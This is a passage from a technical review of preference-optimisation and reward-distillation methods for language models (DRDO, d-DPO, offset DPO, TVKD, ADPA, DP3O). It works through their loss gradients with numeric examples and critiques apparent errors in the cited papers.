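$$\nabla_\theta\big(\Delta - (s_w - s_l)\big)^2 = -2\,\big(\Delta-(s_w-s_l)\big)\,\nabla_\theta(s_w - s_l)$$

The regression loss doesn't include any token probabilities. It changes the shared layers to make the reward head's scores accurate, and any effect on the generated text is a side effect. If developers froze the shared layers and trained only the reward head, the regression loss could fall substantially while every probability in the policy stayed the same.

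The side effect can also make A either more or less likely. Suppose the student's internal state had only two components, and the reward head used one and the language head used the other. The student could then learn the oracle's scores perfectly without becoming any more likely to write A. If both heads used the same component, raising it would change the token probabilities, but the language head's weights would determine whether A became more or less likely.

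Fisch and colleagues' d-DPO, by contrast, fits the policy's implicit reward to the reward model, so the probabilities themselves must change. With Δ = 1 and β = 1, zero loss on the bread pair means that the ratio of A's probability to B's is 2.7 times its value under the reference model. In DRDO, zero regression loss means that the reward head scores A one point above B, but the policy may still generate B most of the time. Fisch and colleagues' theorem that the policy with zero loss is the optimal one therefore has no counterpart for DRDO.

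The regression can still help. To score unfamiliar answers correctly, the shared layers need to represent whatever makes an answer good, such as whether it gives a cause. The preference term can then use those features to raise the probability of good answers on many prompts, whereas the model might otherwise have memorised the wording of each winner. This is the usual argument for training one model on two related tasks, and Nath and colleagues call their loss a multi-task loss. Their small ablation suggests that the regression does help.

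The DRDO paper also lists as an advantage that DRDO can learn from reward scores when labels are missing. The regression does work on unlabelled pairs, but it trains only the reward head and the shared layers. If no pairs were labelled, nothing in the loss would make the policy write the better response more often, whereas d-DPO would work as usual.

The regression term has no weight, so its balance with the preference term depends on the scale of the oracle's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the initial regression loss about a hundred times larger and leaves the preference term unchanged. Nath and colleagues see it as an advantage of DRDO that the regression needs no β. But α has to serve some of the same purpose, and they tried only two values, 0.1 and 1.

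### Focal weighting

The factor (1 − *p_w*)^γ comes from the focal loss, which Lin and colleagues developed for finding objects in images. A detector examines a huge number of patches that obviously contain nothing, and the small losses on these can add up to more than the losses on the few difficult patches. The focal loss multiplies the usual −log *p* by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Examples that the model already gets right then count for very little:

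| Probability of the right answer | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

DRDO replaces *p* with *p_w*, which is DPO's preference probability when β = 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability. According to Nath and colleagues, the focal weight amplifies updates when the preference signal is weak (*p_w* near 0.5) and reduces them when it is strong (*p_w* near 1), whereas DPO's β is the same for every pair.

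The weight never exceeds 1, so it can only shrink an update, and at *p_w* = 0.5 it shrinks the log term to a quarter of its size. The largest weights go to pairs where the policy assigns a much higher probability to the loser than to the winner. Some of these are pairs the policy hasn't learned yet, and others are mislabeled.

More importantly, *p_w* depends on the policy, whereas a pair is ambiguous when annotators disagree about it. A footnote in the DRDO paper warns against confusing the two. In the bread pair, most people prefer A, yet *p_w* is almost zero because A is longer. Two summaries that divide annotators evenly can have any *p_w* between 0 and 1. The focal weight therefore picks out pairs on which the policy's probabilities are close or in the wrong order, whether or not those pairs are ambiguous.

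### A division where unlikelihood needs a product

The logarithm in the preference term is based on unlikelihood training, a method from Welleck and colleagues. To make unwanted text less probable, the method adds −log(1 − *p*) to the supervised loss for each unwanted token, where *p* is the token's probability. The added loss is 2.30 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.1.

For a preference pair, the two losses sum to −log π(*y_w*) − log(1 − π(*y_l*)), which equals −log[π(*y_w*) × (1 − π(*y_l*))]. DRDO's formula divides by 1 − π(*y_l*) instead of multiplying by it, which reverses the effect on the losing response.

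The printed fraction is the winner's share of the probability of all responses other than the loser, since 1 − π(*y_l*) is the chance that the policy writes anything but the loser. Changing the loser's probability doesn't affect this share if the other responses keep their proportions. The share rises when probability moves from a third response to the loser.

This can be seen in the bread example with three possible responses, where C is gibberish. The last two columns show the preference loss with the focal weight included and α left out:

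| Policy | A (winner) | B (loser) | C | Printed formula | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 1.70 |
| 0.05 moves from B to A | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.176 | 1.27 |
| 0.05 moves from C to B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.139 | 1.87 |

Under the printed formula, the biggest improvement comes from making the loser more probable, whereas the product gives the sensible order. If a model could answer only "yes" or "no", the printed fraction would always be 1 and its logarithm 0, so the model would learn nothing from the preference term.

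Nath and colleagues posted two versions of the paper, in October 2024 and January 2025. Both print the division, and so does the pseudocode. The appendix differentiates the printed expression and, with the focal weight held fixed, obtains

$$-\alpha(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(y_l\mid x)}{1-\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The derivative is correct, but the paper labels the second fraction as decreasing the loser's probability. It actually increases that probability, because of the minus sign in front and because gradient descent subtracts the gradient. The code was submitted as supplementary material but does not appear to have been published in a repository, so it is unclear whether the program contains the division or the division is only a slip in the text.

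For long responses the difference is harmless. A loser with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so log(1 − π(*y_l*)) is effectively zero whether it is added or subtracted. The product would not lower such a loser's probability either. The original unlikelihood training avoids this problem by working on single tokens, whose probabilities are large enough to matter.

### Where the push against the loser comes from

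Nath and colleagues report that the losers' log-probabilities fell during DRDO training, and by more than under DPO. The printed formula can produce this fall through the focal weight. The preference term is the weight multiplied by the size of the logarithm, so training can reduce the term by shrinking either one. Since the weight depends on *z_w* − *z_l*, training can shrink it by making the loser less probable.

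Let *S* be the log term, which is almost equal to *z_w* when responses are long. The full derivatives of the preference term are then approximately

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w} \approx -\alpha(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\big(1+\gamma p_w|S|\big), \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l} \approx \alpha(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\,\gamma p_w|S|$$

The 1 in the first expression is the direct push on the winner. The γ*p_w*|*S*| term comes from the focal weight and pushes the winner up and the loser down equally hard. With γ = 2, *p_w* = 0.5 and a log-probability of −40, this term is 2 × 0.5 × 40 = 40 times as strong as the direct push.

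The appendix also derives this part, which is the only one that lowers the loser's probability, but then drops it on the grounds that α is small and the focal weight lies between 0 and 1. Both parts contain α and the focal weight, so small values shrink them by the same factor and cannot justify keeping one over the other.

Its strength varies greatly with *p_w*. In the table, the winner's log-probability stays at −40 while the loser's changes. For comparison, the last column gives DPO's push on each response, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that assigns both responses the same probability.

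| Gap *z_w* − *z_l* | *p_w* | Focal weight | Direct push on winner | Push through the weight | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.0004 | 0.073 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.078 | 0.74 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.00004 | 0.000004 | 0.0004 | 0.038 |

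When *p_w* is near 0, the preference term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the winner, and the loser's log-probability barely moves. When the winner's and loser's log-probabilities are within a few units of each other, DRDO pushes them apart about twenty times as hard as DPO does. When *p_w* is near 1, the gradient through the weight is almost 80 times the direct gradient, but both are close to zero. DPO's gradient is smaller but persists over much larger gaps, and is still 0.012 at a gap of 20.

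The claim that DRDO concentrates on pairs with *p_w* near 0.5 is roughly right, but only because of the part of the gradient that the authors set aside, which peaks at *p_w* = 1/3.

Many pairs will start far from this narrow band. The preferred responses in UltraFeedback average about 169 tokens. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, responses of 150 and 200 tokens differ by 50 in log-probability, so the side of the band a pair starts on depends mostly on length. In the bread pair, the long answer won, so the preference term trains the policy to write it. If the annotator had picked the short answer, *p_w* would have been almost exactly 1 and the focal weight about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, so the label would have had no effect. The preference term should therefore learn mainly from pairs in which the longer answer won. DPO doesn't have this problem at the start of training, because it subtracts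 the reference model's log-probabilities and every gap begins at zero.

Nath and colleagues tried γ values of 0, 1, 2 and 5 and chose 2. They say that larger values destabilise training by imposing larger penalties. In the example above, however, the peak push through the weight rises only slightly, from 1.0 at γ = 1 to 1.2 at γ = 2 and 1.3 at γ = 5. At *p_w* = 0.5, the push with γ = 5 is less than a third of the push with γ = 2. The students trained with γ = 5 also stayed closer to their starting point than those trained with 1 or 2, as one would expect from a weaker term.

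At γ = 0 the focal weight is always 1, so no gradient flows through it and only supervised fine-tuning on the winner remains. If the losers' log-probabilities still fell much faster than under DPO, the code must differ from the published formula. Nath and colleagues included γ = 0 in their search but did not report what happened to the losers' log-probabilities.

### If the program averages over tokens

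All these numbers depend on defining a response's log-probability as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, as the appendix does. Some preference losses use the average per token instead, to remove the effect of length. DRDO would behave very differently with an average.

Two averages seldom differ by much. A difference of 1 in either direction keeps *p_w* between 0.27 and 0.73 and the focal weight between 0.07 and 0.53, so the extreme cases in the last table would disappear. The sign of the loser's term would matter again, however, because the exponential of an average is a typical token probability and not a vanishingly small number. The next table gives both responses the same average, so that *p_w* = 0.5, with γ = 2. It shows the total push on the loser as a multiple of the direct push on the winner:

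| Average log-probability | Typical token probability | Printed formula | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 2.90 down | 3.10 down |
| −2 | 0.14 | 1.70 down | 2.30 down |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 up | 2.04 down |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 1.97 up | 2.97 down |

The two formulas nearly agree for a policy that predicts its tokens poorly. When the average log-probability per token is −1, the division's upward push on the loser's probability cancels the focal weight's downward push, and for a more confident policy the printed formula makes the loser more probable. The reported fall in the losers' log-probabilities therefore fits the printed formula if log-probabilities are summed over tokens. If they are averaged, the fall fits the printed formula only if the policy is rather unsure of its tokens, but it fits the product in every row.

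### What happens on ambiguous pairs

Nath and colleagues designed the preference term for ambiguous pairs, where they believe DPO's updates cancel out. The focal weight is meant to keep the updates from vanishing until the model clearly distinguishes the winner from the loser.

With several annotators per pair, DRDO's updates would balance in much the same way as DPO's. For long responses, |*S*| changes little during training in proportion to its size, so with γ = 2 the preference term is roughly a constant times (1 − *p_w*)². This is the squared error of a forecast that gave the winner a probability of *p_w*. Suppose a share *q* of annotators prefer A, and let *p* be σ of A's log-probability minus B's. If the two responses have similar log-probabilities, the average loss is proportional to

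$$q\,(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2$$

which is lowest at *p* = *q*. An even split therefore brings the two probabilities together, and if 60% prefer A, the policy settles at writing A three times for every two times it writes B. This only works for γ = 2. With γ = 1, the same 60% would drive *p* all the way to 1, and with γ = 5 it would stop at about 0.53. Nath and colleagues chose γ = 2 by trial and because it had worked in earlier research on focal losses, but this gives a theoretical reason to prefer it.

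When two answers tie, d-DPO would keep the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, which might be ten to one because one answer is shorter or more fluent. DRDO has no reference model, so an even split means both answers get equal probability, whatever their lengths.

Most real datasets have only one label per pair, so the preference term keeps making the recorded winner more probable relative to the other response, even if the oracle scores the two as equal. Meanwhile, the regression trains the reward head to give both the same score. Both can happen because the two terms train different outputs. The oracle's tie is good evidence that the label is close to random, but it does not weaken the preference term's effect on that pair.

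DRDO may also have an advantage over DPO in how far it pushes. Once the winner's log-probability leads by 3, making it 20 times as probable as the loser, the push through the weight has fallen from 1.0 at the start to 0.017. DPO's push with β = 0.1 has hardly weakened by then. A student that sees an arbitrary label several times may therefore overfit it less under DRDO. This benefit would come from the push stopping early, which is nearly the opposite of the benefit the paper describes.

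How much a model can learn from the labels on ambiguous pairs depends on where the labels came from. In TL;DR, a person chose between the summaries, and even a hesitant choice should agree with the majority somewhat more often than not. Over many pairs, such choices can reveal a weak general preference, such as one for summaries that mention the outcome of a story. In UltraFeedback, a label on a pair with equal GPT-4 scores adds little or no information.

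DRDO addresses only how strong a preference is. Nath and colleagues distinguish this aim from pluralism, in which different groups of people want different answers and each pair may have several labels. They acknowledge that equal scores or low confidence can be a sign of such disagreement, but DRDO still trains one policy with one oracle.

The oracle learns from the same labels as the student, so a single label on an ambiguous pair also pushes apart the oracle's scores for the two responses. Those scores end up nearly equal only if training on other pairs brings them back together. The student receives each label both directly and through the oracle, so a labelling error can reach it by both routes. Nath and colleagues argue that the problems with DPO's implicit reward are less serious in a separate reward model. One reason to agree is that a reward model can give two responses very different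 scores without moving probability to some third response. But their argument assumes that an oracle with enough data approximates human preferences reasonably well, which they call their only strong modelling assumption.

### Lemma 2 and the claim that d-DPO diverges

The DRDO paper also gives a theoretical argument against the form of reward distillation that Fisch and colleagues proposed. Lemma 2 is about e-DPO, but its proof uses a single reward model instead of an ensemble, so it applies to d-DPO. According to the lemma, d-DPO avoids DPO's failure on ambiguous pairs during training but fails in the same way at convergence, when the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, relative to the reference model, goes to infinity.

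The proof starts correctly. At convergence the loss is zero, so for any pair

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} = e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The paper then cites Lemma 1(b) for the claim that the left side goes to infinity, but that lemma is about DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. In d-DPO, the right side determines the ratio, which is finite whenever the oracle's scores are finite and exactly 1 on an ambiguous pair with Δ = 0. The conclusion also contradicts the paper's assumptions, which make the true reward finite for every response and equal for both responses in an ambiguous pair.

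The lemma could hold if the assumption of finite rewards were dropped. According to the proof, reward estimates can become extremely large without regularisation, and a Bradley-Terry oracle trained too long on single labels could produce such estimates. But DRDO would receive the same scores. With Δ = 50 and a reward head that starts near zero, the gradient of the regression with respect to the head's score difference is about 100 in size, while that of the preference term in the earlier example never gets much larger than 1.2, so the regression would dominate the training of the shared layers.

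DRDO has some protection that d-DPO lacks. At β = 0.1, d-DPO would have to multiply the probability ratio by *e*⁵⁰⁰ to match that score, whereas DRDO can match it partly by enlarging the weights of its reward head, which doesn't affect the text the model generates. The language term in the oracle's loss may also help keep the scores moderate, but d-DPO could use an oracle with the same term.

A sounder criticism of d-DPO is that zero loss on the training pairs doesn't constrain the policy on responses outside them. DRDO has this weakness too. The bad policy from earlier writes A with probability 0.001, B with probability 0.000001, and gibberish the rest of the time. Its preference term is 7 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the good policy that writes A 90% of the time, and the reward head can bring the regression term to zero for both. The loss favours the good policy, but by far too little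 to steer training towards it.

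## How else can oracle scores and preference labels be combined?

DRDO trains the policy's probabilities on the labels and a separate reward head on the scores. Most other methods apply both signals to the policy's probabilities, so the scores directly affect what the policy writes. These methods differ mainly in where the score enters the loss. Below, *u* is again the policy's implicit reward for the labelled winner minus that for the loser, and Δ is the oracle's reward difference for the same two responses.

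### A margin for the winner to exceed

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset *m* from the gap before computing the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(u - m), \qquad m = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

Here *f* is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the offset. At α = 0 the loss reduces to DPO's. The derivative with respect to *u* is −σ(*m* − *u*), so an offset of 2 raises the initial push towards the winner from 0.50 to 0.88. The push weakens once *u* passes 2 but never reaches zero, so with one label per pair the gap can still grow without limit, as it can under DPO.

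In the main experiments *f* is the logarithm and α is 1. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so a small score gap *g* makes the offset negative and weakens the push. At the start of training the push is exactly *g*/(1 + *g*):

| Score gap | Offset | Initial push on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 |

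This version gives much less weight to near-ties than DPO does, and somewhat more to clear wins. This is a reasonable way to treat ambiguous pairs, but the result depends on the units of the scores.

Amini and colleagues first trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, using scores from a sentiment classifier. They ran each method 28 times with different values of β and random seeds, and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both sentiment and KL divergence from the starting model. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% did. In a similar test on toxic text with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the offset cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods had similar results.

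The gain on TL;DR is less certain. The scores there were human quality ratings on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 compared summaries from 6-billion-parameter policies on 100 prompts. The offset policy won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of comparisons with the DPO policy at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts, sampling error alone gives each win rate a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is clearly above an even split.

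In all three experiments, the response labeled the winner was the one with the higher score, so the labels added no information beyond the scores. The comparison with DPO therefore tests whether knowing the size of the score gap helps more than knowing only which response scored higher. If a label contradicted the scores, the gap would be negative and its logarithm undefined.

*OPTune* (2024) uses the scores to weight each pair's DPO loss. A positive weight can strengthen or weaken the push towards the winner, but cannot reverse it.

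A more recent method, from *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), sets the margin *m* from annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred the winner, and also learns a scale *q* for each prompt. One version of the loss replaces *u* − *m* with *u*/*q* − *m*, and the other replaces it with (*u* − *m*)/*q*. If *m* = 2 and *q* = 2, the gap *u* has to reach 4 to clear the margin in the first version. In the second it only has to reach 2, but the scale makes the loss less sensitive to the gap on either side of that point.

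The researchers prove that a single comparison cannot determine a prompt's scale, and most prompts have only one comparison. They therefore fit a small network on data from all prompts to predict the scale from a prompt's features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with the second version and length normalisation beat a matched DPO policy 68.0% of the time on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800, as judged by a reward model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. The gain may come from the margins, the scale or the length normalisation, since the two policies differ in all three.

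DPO already includes a margin if responses are compared by plain log-probabilities instead of implicit rewards. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) observes that this margin is the reference model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability, the margin is negative, and the loss can be low while the policy still gives that response the higher probability. Suppose A is the preferred response, but the reference model gives A 0.20 and B 0.80, a log-probability gap of −1.39. An offset of 1 at β = 1 raises the margin to −0.39, where the policy still generates B about 60% of the time.

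When the offset is simply Δ, the loss has a useful interpretation. *u* − Δ is the implicit reward gap that DPO would compute if its reference model were the optimal policy for the oracle's scores. The method is therefore DPO on the labels with the ideal result of d-DPO as its reference, although training starts from the ordinary one. If a share *q* of many annotators prefer the first response, the gap settles at

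$$u = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \Delta$$

The effects of the labels and the scores add together. If 73% of people prefer A and the oracle correctly gives Δ = 1, the gap settles at 2 instead of 1. This counts the same preference twice, which has the same effect as halving β.

### A reward from the teacher's value function

Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), which Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, designed for small models, has no reward model. Its teacher is a larger language model trained with DPO. At each point in a response, the teacher assigns a raw score *Q* (a logit) to every possible next token, and the method combines these into one number, the value of the text so far:

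$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

The value is high when, according to the teacher, there are many promising ways to continue. Each token the student generates gets an extra reward equal to the change in value, *V*(after) − *V*(before).

This construction is called potential-based shaping and comes from a theorem Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Suppose the teacher's value is 1.0 after the prompt and then 1.6, 1.4 and 2.0 after the three tokens of a response. Each token's bonus is the change in value, so the bonuses are +0.6, −0.2 and +0.6. They sum to 1.0, the last value minus the first, because the intermediate values always cancel. If all responses to the prompt ended at the same value, they would earn the same total bonus, so the bonus could guide learning without changing which response is best.

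The last condition is essential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the potential must be zero in every terminal state, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that a nonzero potential there can change the optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly weaker condition, that the final term must not depend on the actions taken.

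Kwon and colleagues claim that their bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their proof notes that the total depends only on the start and end states, and concludes that it doesn't depend on the actions. But when a language model writes text, the end state is the prompt plus the whole response, so it depends on every action. After the cancellation, and with the reference model included, their loss is

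$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TVKD}} = -\log\sigma\big(u - \alpha\,[V(x,y_w) - V(x,y_l)]\big)$$

where *V*(*x*, *y*) is the teacher's value at the end of the response. This is DPO with an offset. If the final values were zero, as the theorem requires, the offset would disappear and the teacher would have no effect at all. Since they are not zero, the teacher can move the optimum, and with many annotators per pair it moves it by exactly the offset. With one label per pair, the gap has no finite optimum with or without the teacher, so the offset matters only because training stops early.

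The labels determine the direction of every update, and the teacher changes only its size. It is also doubtful that the final value measures quality. DPO trains only the teacher's probabilities, and adding the same number to all the logits at one position changes *V* without changing those probabilities. In the paper's check, the bonus identified the preferred response 25.8% of the time, compared with 19.6% for plain log-probabilities. Guessing between two responses would give 50%. Unless the check counts accuracy in an unusual way, the bonus is usually higher for the rejected response.

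With a Llama-3.1-8B teacher and a Llama-3.2-1B student, TVKD still scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, the conversation test (3.97 versus 3.70). Using the gap between the teacher's two most probable next tokens as the potential gave 3.90, which suggests that interpreting the potential as a value function explains little of the gain.

### A signal for every token

In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) also use a DPO-trained teacher, but their method, ADPA, compares it with a copy from before its DPO training. (This is a different Gao from the first author of *REBEL*.) The advantage of each possible next token *a* is β log(π_dpo(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)), which is positive if preference training made the teacher more likely to choose *a*. The advantages of the tokens in a response add up to the teacher's implicit reward for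 the whole response, so ADPA splits that reward into one score per token.

The student first writes a response ŷ to each prompt. The loss then combines supervised training on a good response *y* with the average log ratio at every position of ŷ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y) - \gamma\sum_t\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)}$$

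Suppose the student is about to choose the first word of its answer about stale bread, and only three words are possible. The last column shows how the second term changes the student's logits when γ = 1:

| Next word | Teacher before DPO | Teacher after DPO | Log ratio | Student | Push on student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starch | 0.10 | 0.30 | +1.10 | 0.10 | +0.14 |
| it | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 | 0.70 | −0.26 |
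| the | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.29 | 0.20 | +0.12 |

Comparing the teacher with its earlier copy makes the term favour "starch", the word that preference training promoted most. Without the earlier copy, the term would favour "the", the teacher's most probable word. In an ablation with a 1.8-billion-parameter student, removing the earlier copy lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.12 to 3.78.

The second term is lowest when the student always writes "starch", although the teacher would write it only 30% of the time. The supervised term keeps the student from this extreme, which may be why quality dropped in the experiments when γ exceeded 3. The supervised term also lets the student learn directly from preference data, by imitating good responses. Otherwise, the preference labels affect the student only through the teacher's DPO training.

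Kwon and colleagues later repeated the main ADPA experiment, so there are two sets of MT-Bench scores for 1-billion-parameter Llama students with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. ADPA+ is a version of ADPA that starts from a student already trained to imitate the teacher.

| Training | ADPA paper, DPO-MIX-7K | ADPA paper, HelpSteer2 | TVKD paper, DPO-MIX-7K | TVKD paper, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
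| Supervised only | 3.34 | 3.13 | 3.56 | 3.43 |
| DPO | 3.40 | 3.38 | 3.70 | 3.77 |
| d-DPO | 3.21 | 3.34 | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 3.62 | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| ADPA+ | 4.02 | 3.99 | – | – |
| TVKD | – | – | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| DPO teacher | 6.26 | 6.38 | 5.74 | 5.63 |

The papers used different GPT-4 models as judges, so only comparisons within a column are fair. ADPA scored 0.48 and 0.24 higher than DPO in its own paper, but 0.03 higher and 0.20 lower in the repeat. In each paper the new method came first, which is common when researchers tune their own method most carefully. In both papers, d-DPO scored slightly worse than DPO, and every student scored far below its teacher.

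A 2026 method, *DUET*, applies a similar idea to teaching models to obey prohibitions. It finds the positions where a compliant teacher and a non-compliant one disagree most, then pulls the student towards the compliant teacher and away from the other. It uses text the student writes during training and needs no preference pairs.

### A weighted sum of two losses

The most direct combination adds a DPO loss and a distillation loss on the same implicit rewards. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) do this with the cross-entropy form of distillation and call the method DP3O. With a weight *w* on the oracle and *p* = σ(Δ) as its preference probability for the labelled winner, the loss can be written as

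$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-w)\log\sigma(u) - w\,\big[p\log\sigma(u) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-u)\big]$$

The terms combine into a single soft-label loss with target probability (1 − *w*) + *wp*, which is a weighted average of the label, counted as 100%, and the oracle's probability. At *w* = 0.5, an oracle probability of 73% gives a target of 87%, and a tie gives 75%. The target is below 100% for any *w* above zero, so the gap has a finite optimum.

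If the oracle's probability is as reliable as the average of nine independent labels on a pair, the actual label should count as the tenth, so the oracle's weight *w* should be 0.9. A fixed *w* cannot be right for every pair, because an oracle is more reliable on some prompts than on others.

Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O outperformed existing offline methods on chat tests. It roughly matched iterative DPO, which needs fresh responses in every round, and took about 42% less training time. They also prove that DP3O can generalise better than DPO if the preference model is accurate enough. If the model is not, developers can use the weight to rely more on the labels.

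### When the label and the oracle disagree

Labels and scores do conflict in real data. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a prompt from UltraFeedback that asked for only a single number between 1 and 14. The response labelled as the winner began with the right number, but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and partly wrong solutions. The paper's method, which estimates how reliable each label is, gave this label a confidence of about 0.04.

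In a simpler case, an annotator chose A but the oracle scores B higher by 1, so Δ = −1. A and B are the only possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, β = 1, and the policy starts at the reference. A negative derivative moves the policy towards A. For TVKD, the weighted difference in teacher values is also −1. For ADPA, each response is one token and the teacher's log ratio is higher for B by 1.

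| Loss | Derivative at *u* = 0 | First move | Where *u* settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.50 | towards A | no limit |
| DPO with Δ as the offset, or TVKD | −0.27 | towards A | no limit |
| ADPA, imitating A, γ = 1.5 | −0.13 | towards A | 0.69 |
| ADPA, imitating A, γ = 3 | +0.25 | towards B | −0.69 |
| Half DPO, half cross-entropy | −0.13 | towards A | 0.55 |
| Half DPO, half squared error | +0.75 | towards B | −0.67 |
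| Cross-entropy distillation alone | +0.23 | towards B | −1 |
| d-DPO | +2.00 | towards B | −1 |

An offset slows the move towards A but cannot reverse it, however confident the oracle is. In a weighted sum, the result depends on the weight and the type of distillation loss. With cross-entropy, the policy moves towards B only if *w* exceeds 0.68. Squared error moves the policy towards B even with equal weights, because its gradient is much larger at this distance from the target. DRDO would move its policy towards A while its reward head learned to score B higher.

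The conflict in this example is weaker than it looks. At Δ = −1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 27 of 100 annotators will choose A, so one vote for A is compatible with a correct oracle. A policy that ends up strongly preferring A gives that vote far too much weight. If the oracle is as reliable as nine labels, the weighted sum with *w* = 0.9 sets a target of 34% for A, and *u* settles at −0.65. At Δ = −5, the model predicts that fewer than one annotator in 100 will choose A, so a vote for A is much more likely to mean that the annotator or the oracle made a mistake.

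*PLC-DPO* (2026) tries to identify such mistakes during training by estimating whether each label is correct, flipped or really a tie. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several other methods that don't need an oracle, including label smoothing and a method that looks for wrong labels by comparing how predictable the two responses are to a model.

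### Does an oracle trained on the same labels add anything?

Distilling an oracle trained only on the dataset's own labels should apparently add nothing to DPO, because the oracle contains no further human judgement. Zhang and colleagues base this objection on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that transforming data cannot add information to it.

The theorem limits how much information is available, but a particular training method may use only part of it. An oracle can, for example, smooth out noise in the labels. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more detailed answer in each of a hundred similar pairs. Each label is 0 or 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.46 around the true share. An oracle that treats the pairs as similar can estimate the share from all hundred labels, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Its score for each pair then reflects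 the strength of preference, which no single label contains. But training the policy also averages over the hundred pairs, so the oracle helps only if it generalises across them better than the policy does.

Zhang and colleagues compared DPO's implicit rewards with those of separate preference models that had a linear reward head. They trained both on pairs from a public dialogue dataset, labelled by a Mistral-7B reward model that they treated as the true judge. Both started from the same fine-tuned Pythia checkpoints, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The separate models came closer to the judge's preference probabilities and ranked newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did, as in the studies that Fisch and colleagues cite.

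This is good evidence against the objection, with one reservation. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula for DPO's preference probabilities omits β. If their code also omitted it and β was below 1, DPO's probabilities would look too extreme, but the omission would not affect its ranking accuracy.

Iterative DPO also beat offline DPO in this setting, although its preference model had learned from the same original labels. The researchers attribute part of the gain to that model, but the iterative policies also trained on new responses. DP3O nearly closed the gap without generating new responses, which supports the researchers' explanation.

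Smoothing works less well if the oracle has memorised the labels it is supposed to smooth. Khorasani and colleagues avoid a similar problem when they learn their prompt scales. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. Each policy then scores only the group it was not trained on. Developers could train oracles in the same way, so that a wrong label would not directly raise the oracle's score for the response it favours.

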